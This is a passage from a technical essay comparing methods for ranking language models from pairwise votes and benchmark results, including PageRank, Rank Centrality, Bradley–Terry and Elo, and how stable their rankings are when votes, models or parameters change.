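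When missing pairs are left out, eigenvector centrality fails differently, giving the whole score to the group with the larger eigenvalue and zero to all other models. For two separate pairs of models, one with a 3 to 1 record and the other evenly matched, the eigenvalues are 0.433 and 0.5. Both models in the even pair therefore rank above the model that won three quarters of its comparisons.

One can also discard models until no comparisons are missing. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, did this with 140,000 votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). They searched for the largest group in which every pair of models had been compared, which left 46 models.

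The votes contained cycles, so no ranking could agree with the majority in every pair. Each ranking's score is the average share of votes that agree with it across pairs. A random order scores 50%, a Bradley–Terry fit 62.6% and HodgeRank 62.5%. The upper limit is 63.7%, though the cycles may prevent any ranking from reaching it. The test did not include PageRank or Rank Centrality. Still, the 0.1-point gap between Bradley–Terry and HodgeRank suggests that the choice of method matters little once every pair has been compared, even when the votes contain cycles.

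The study's main aim was to reduce the number of votes. A sorting algorithm chose which pairs to compare, and each comparison stopped once there was enough evidence for a winner. This reached 61.0% agreement with about a tenth of the votes, so a sparse set of comparisons can be nearly as good as a full one if the pairs are well chosen.

### Four methods on human votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares ranking methods on two sets of human votes. The Chatbot Arena set is uneven, with 244,978 votes on 57 models and between 954 and 30,416 votes per model. The SLAM set, from a tool for evaluating models on a company's own tasks, is nearly balanced, with 2,858 votes on 11 models and between 501 and 529 votes per model.

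The four methods were Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko refines Elo by also tracking how uncertain each rating is, so the rating of a model with few results changes more. The Markov chain is a random walk adapted from a method for ranking college football teams. A walker at a model picks one of that model's matches at random, then goes to the winner with probability 0.8 and to the loser with probability 0.2.

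They used three measures. The first is how often the final ranking puts three models in the order i, j, k when i usually beats j and j usually beats k. The second is an F1 score that compares predicted and actual wins. Each method learns from 75% of the votes and predicts how many times each model will beat each other model in the rest. For example, predicting eight wins when there were six gives 0.857. The third is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The table shows each method's correlation with a simple ranking by win rate.

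| Method | Triples in order, Arena | Triples in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM | Correlation with win rate, Arena | Correlation with win rate, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

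On the balanced data, the methods perform almost identically. The SLAM percentages in the second column are consistent with 120 triples, which would mean the best and worst methods differ by only six triples. On the uneven data, the Markov chain has the lowest value on every measure.

This seems to be because the chain divides by each model's own number of matches, while Rank Centrality uses the same divisor for every model. If all the models are equally strong and every record is even, the chance of moving from i to j is half the number of matches between them, divided by i's total. The flows then balance when each model's score is proportional to its number of matches. In the Arena, where that number ranges from 954 to 30,416, two equally good models could differ in score by a factor of 32. A large difference in skill has a much smaller effect. If one of two models wins every match, their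 scores differ only by a factor of 4 (0.8 to 0.2).

When every pair meets equally often, the divisor is the same for all models, so this distortion disappears. The chain then becomes Rank Centrality with each win rate p replaced by 0.2 + 0.6p. On a complete benchmark with ties split, the chain would rank the models by accuracy. So the poor Arena result is evidence against this chain on uneven data, but not against Rank Centrality, which Daynauth and colleagues did not test.

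They recommend Glicko for large, uneven data sets and Bradley–Terry for small or balanced ones. They advise against Elo because its rankings change with its settings and with the order of the votes, even after averaging over 1,000 random orders. They consider the Markov chain usable on small, balanced data.

The recommendation for uneven data depends on the F1 scores, since Bradley–Terry kept many more triples in order than Glicko. The F1 comparison is a bit puzzling. Daynauth and colleagues say that Bradley–Terry overestimates strong models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But a Bradley–Terry fit makes each model's expected wins equal its actual wins on the fitting data, so I would not expect a large overestimate for a model with this many results. The treatment of ties may explain it. I would give the triples result more weight, at least when the goal is a ranking.

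 That measure looks only at the order, whereas F1 also depends on the size of the scores.

### What other tests of graph-based methods cover

Ustalov tested the methods in Evalica for correctness and speed, but did not compare their rankings. The correctness test required independent Rust and Python implementations to give the same output on the same input. On 9,000 crowdsourced comparisons among 59 language models, each method took about five milliseconds in Rust. At that speed, recomputing the ranking 59 times, leaving out a different model each time, would take about a third of a second, so it is easy to check how much a leaderboard depends on any one model.

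Rank Centrality did badly in a test that used it to produce training rewards rather than to rank models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model compares several candidate answers to the same prompt, and the results become a training reward. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with rewards from several ranking methods, then measured its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

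| Source of the reward | Win rate on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 49.1% |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9% |
| Plain win rate | 51.6% |
| HodgeRank | 52.5% |
| Their own method, which removes comparisons that cause cycles | 52.9% |

These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of about one point, so the differences among the top methods are small. Rank Centrality fell behind mostly on writing prompts, where it reached 49.8% and plain win rate reached 58.8%.

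A likely reason is that each pair of answers is compared only once. An answer that beats all the others then gets a Rank Centrality score of 1 and the rest get 0, so the reward doesn't distinguish among the other answers. With thousands of comparisons per pair this would rarely happen, so the result is weak evidence about ranking models on a benchmark.

### Changing the pool of models

PageRank can reverse the order of two models when a third model's results change, even if every pair of models has been compared. In the earlier ten-question example, A solved ten questions, B nine and C none, and PageRank ranked B first. The table shows what happens if C solves more questions while A's and B's answers stay the same.

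| Questions C solves | PageRank (d = 0.85): A | B | C | Rank Centrality: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.083 | 0.555 | 0.434 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.409 | 0.187 | 0.521 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 3 | 0.3895 | 0.3894 | 0.221 | 0.503 | 0.403 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.368 | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.465 | 0.377 | 0.158 |

A and B swap places once C solves three questions. Each right answer gives C half a win against A, so part of A's score goes to C instead of B. Under Rank Centrality, A stays first throughout.

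Rank Centrality loses this protection when ties are dropped. In the running example, the scores without ties were 0.484 for B, 0.419 for A and 0.097 for C. If we delete C, only A's 4–3 record against B remains, and A leads B by 0.571 to 0.429. Deleting a model also changes the order in the Bradley–Terry fit on the eight questions from Hariri and colleagues. The fit ranked G above F, with H last, but without H, F ranks above G because of its 3–2 record against G.

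In both cases, deleting the lowest-ranked model reverses the order of the others. Chèze and Fieux (2025), in *The Inversion Paradox and Ranking Methods in Tournaments*, call this the inversion paradox and prove that a wide class of methods cannot avoid it. Their theorem covers every method with three properties:

- If each player meets every other once and there are no upsets, the method ranks them in the obvious order.
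- Adding a perfectly balanced cycle of results, in which everyone has as many wins as losses, does not change the ranking.
- If one set of results repeats often enough, its ranking eventually prevails over any other results.

For any such method, there are tournaments in which removing the last player reverses the ranking of all the others. Examples include ranking by number of wins and the Massey and Colley methods, which college football has used. Massey's method chooses ratings whose differences best match the score margins, and Colley's is a related method that uses only wins and losses. Chèze and Fieux also construct examples for PageRank on win counts.

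The theorem does not affect an accuracy ranking on a complete benchmark, because deleting a model leaves every other model's accuracy unchanged. Any method that must follow accuracy therefore keeps the remaining models in the same order. The proof uses tournaments with cycles, which cannot occur on a benchmark with complete comparisons. Votes can contain cycles, so the paradox could occur in rankings based on votes.

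Chèze and Fieux also give a four-player tournament that separates the methods. The entries are the row player's wins over the column player:

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| P2 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| P3 | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| P4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |

Some pairs met twice and others up to seven times. Four methods give four different orders, and Rank Centrality, which Chèze and Fieux did not include, gives a fifth:

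| Method | Order |
|---|---|
| Number of wins | P1, P4, P3, P2 |
| Massey | P1, P3, P4, P2 |
| Colley | P1, P3, P2, P4 |
| PageRank on win counts, any damping factor | P4, P1, P3, P2 |
| Rank Centrality | P3, P1, P4, P2 |

Rank Centrality gives P1 to P4 scores of 0.258, 0.208, 0.293 and 0.241. P3 comes first because it won two of three matches against each of P1 and P2, and Rank Centrality gives these short records the same weight as P1's 5–2 record against P4. Undamped PageRank on win rates gives the same order as Rank Centrality here, so the difference between the last two rows comes from using counts instead of rates. With so few results, none of the five orders is very reliable.

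### One upset in a perfect season

In a round robin, every player meets every other once, so no comparisons are missing. Chartier, Kreutzer and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity and Stability of Ranking Vectors*, studied how Colley, Massey and a version of PageRank respond when one result in such a tournament changes. They started from a perfect season, in which the better team always wins. According to *Mathematically ranking ranking methods* (2011), a summary from the society that published the paper, all three methods recovered the right order, but only Colley and Massey gave evenly spaced ratings.

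A single upset changed the Colley and Massey rankings only for the two teams involved. With PageRank, one upset in some cases rearranged the whole ranking. The low positions were the most sensitive, and Amy Langville, one of the researchers, questioned whether PageRank should produce a full ranking rather than a list of the top few.

The earlier five-team tournament, a perfect season in alphabetical order except that E beats A, shows how this happens. PageRank at d = 0.85 gives these scores without and with the upset:

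| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect season | 0.407 | 0.220 | 0.154 | 0.120 | 0.099 |
| E beats A | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.273 |

E jumps from last to second because it now receives all of A's links, and this pushes down three teams whose own results did not change. Low positions are also fragile because the scores there are close together. In the perfect season, the gap between the top two teams is 0.187 but the gap between the bottom two is only 0.021, so a small disturbance is enough to reorder the bottom two.

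One upset in a round robin is a harsher test than a benchmark would normally impose, because it changes a win rate from 1 to 0. In the mathematics study, each pair had 2,400 comparisons, so changing one mark moves the win rate by about 0.0002 when ties count as half a win. Repeating the PageRank study on a benchmark would require changing thousands of marks to produce an upset this large.

Small changes in the weights can also reorder an eigenvector centrality ranking when some pairs have no edge. *Changing the Ranking in Eigenvector Centrality of a Weighted Graph* (Benzi and Guglielmi, 2025) gives an example with four nodes and eight weighted edges, where the top two scores are 0.584 and 0.567. Changing each weight by less than 3% makes these scores 0.5772 and 0.5774, so the two nodes swap places.

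They argue that the gap between two scores is a poor guide to robustness, because in some graphs even large changes to the weights cannot close a small gap. They instead compute the smallest change in the weights that makes the top scores equal. The gap is a better guide on a complete benchmark with ties split, because eigenvector scores are then a linear function of accuracy. If one changes marks instead of arbitrary weights, the accuracy gap gives the exact number of marks that must change.

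### The damping factor

The damping factor d controls how far a disturbance spreads in PageRank. If the links from a model change, the walker's next position changes, and with probability d it carries the error into the following step. Suppose that the changes in any one model's transition probabilities add up to at most e. The total change in the scores is then at most

$$(d + d^2 + d^3 + \dots)\,e = \frac{d}{1-d}\,e$$

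The multiplier is 1 at d = 0.5, about 5.7 at d = 0.85 and 99 at d = 0.99. Langville and Meyer, in *Deeper Inside PageRank*, explain the usual value of 0.85 as a compromise that accounts for both this sensitivity and the speed of the calculation.

Changing d itself by a small amount x moves the scores by at most 2x/(1 − d) in total, so going from 0.85 to 0.86 could shift them by as much as 0.13. In practice, the effect is much smaller when the comparisons are complete. In the running example, going from 0.85 to 0.5 changes the three scores by 0.014 in total.

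Changing d can still alter the order of two models that are nearly tied. In the ten-question example with C solving three questions, A leads B by 0.0001 at d = 0.85, and B leads A by 0.0002 without random jumps. These margins are too small to be meaningful, but a leaderboard that shows only ranks would hide that.

Both bounds treat the graph as given, but its shape also affects how stable the ranking is. *Link Analysis, Eigenvectors and Stability* (Ng, Zheng and Jordan, 2001) derives conditions under which PageRank and the related method HITS stay stable when some links change, and gives examples of instability when those conditions fail. *Ranking stability and super-stable nodes in complex networks* (2011) finds that PageRank's ranking is sensitive to changes in random networks, which makes it unreliable for incomplete or noisy data. It also finds that in networks where a few nodes have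 a very large share of the links, some nodes keep their rank under almost any change.

A sparse comparison graph in which each model has roughly the same number of opponents is closer to the first kind. This is a reason for caution about PageRank on incomplete votes, although neither study used comparisons between models. However, PageRank outperformed a count of wins early in the season in the leagues that Zhou and colleagues simulated. When there are few results, information about opponents' strength is more useful but also noisier.

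### Removing a handful of votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model leads a leaderboard. They tested only the Bradley–Terry model, counting each tie as half a win for each side.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so they used an approximation. They fitted the model to all the votes and estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between two closely ranked models. Then they removed the votes with the largest effect in the desired direction and fitted the model again. The second fit is exact, so every change of leader they report is real. The search can miss smaller sets, so changing the leader may take fewer removals than they report.

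| Data | Votes or matches removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
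| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-place model moved into first when two of its losses were removed, one to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Removing three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

Losses to weak models have this much influence because, in a Bradley–Terry fit, each result affects a model's estimated strength in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. A loss has a weight of 0.5 if the model had a 50% chance of avoiding it, and 0.95 if the model had a 95% chance.

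MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model data sets. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is because its 80 questions were carefully written and experts judged the answers in the human version. It also has only six models, so its top two may be further apart. The researchers found no consistent difference between human and AI judges.

The Chatbot Arena result mostly means that the top two models were nearly tied. The two votes were the worst possible pair to remove out of 57,477, and losing two at random would almost never change which model came first. Still, many readers treat first place as meaningful, and in this case it depended on two odd votes. People can also cast dishonest votes to change a leaderboard on purpose.

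No similar study seems to exist for PageRank, eigenvector centrality or Rank Centrality. Rank Centrality on win rates could well be more fragile than Bradley–Terry, because it weights every pair equally. In the running example with ties dropped, B's one win over C puts B first. Removing that comparison, one of 16 decisive ones, changes the scores to 0.426 for A, 0.319 for B and 0.255 for C. Bradley–Terry ranks A first with or without it.

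On a complete benchmark with ties split, an evaluator can calculate how many deletions would swap two models without running a search. Deleting a question-trial for every model shrinks the gap between two models by one mark if the higher-ranked model was right on it and the other was wrong. The number of deletions needed to swap them is therefore their gap in marks plus one. On AIME'25, the best two models had accuracies of 0.804 and 0.729, a gap of about 180 marks, so changing the leader would require deleting about 7.5% of the 2,400 trials. Phi-4-reasoning and the low-effort version of gpt-oss-20b, in the middle of the table, differ by two or three marks, so deleting three or four trials would swap them.
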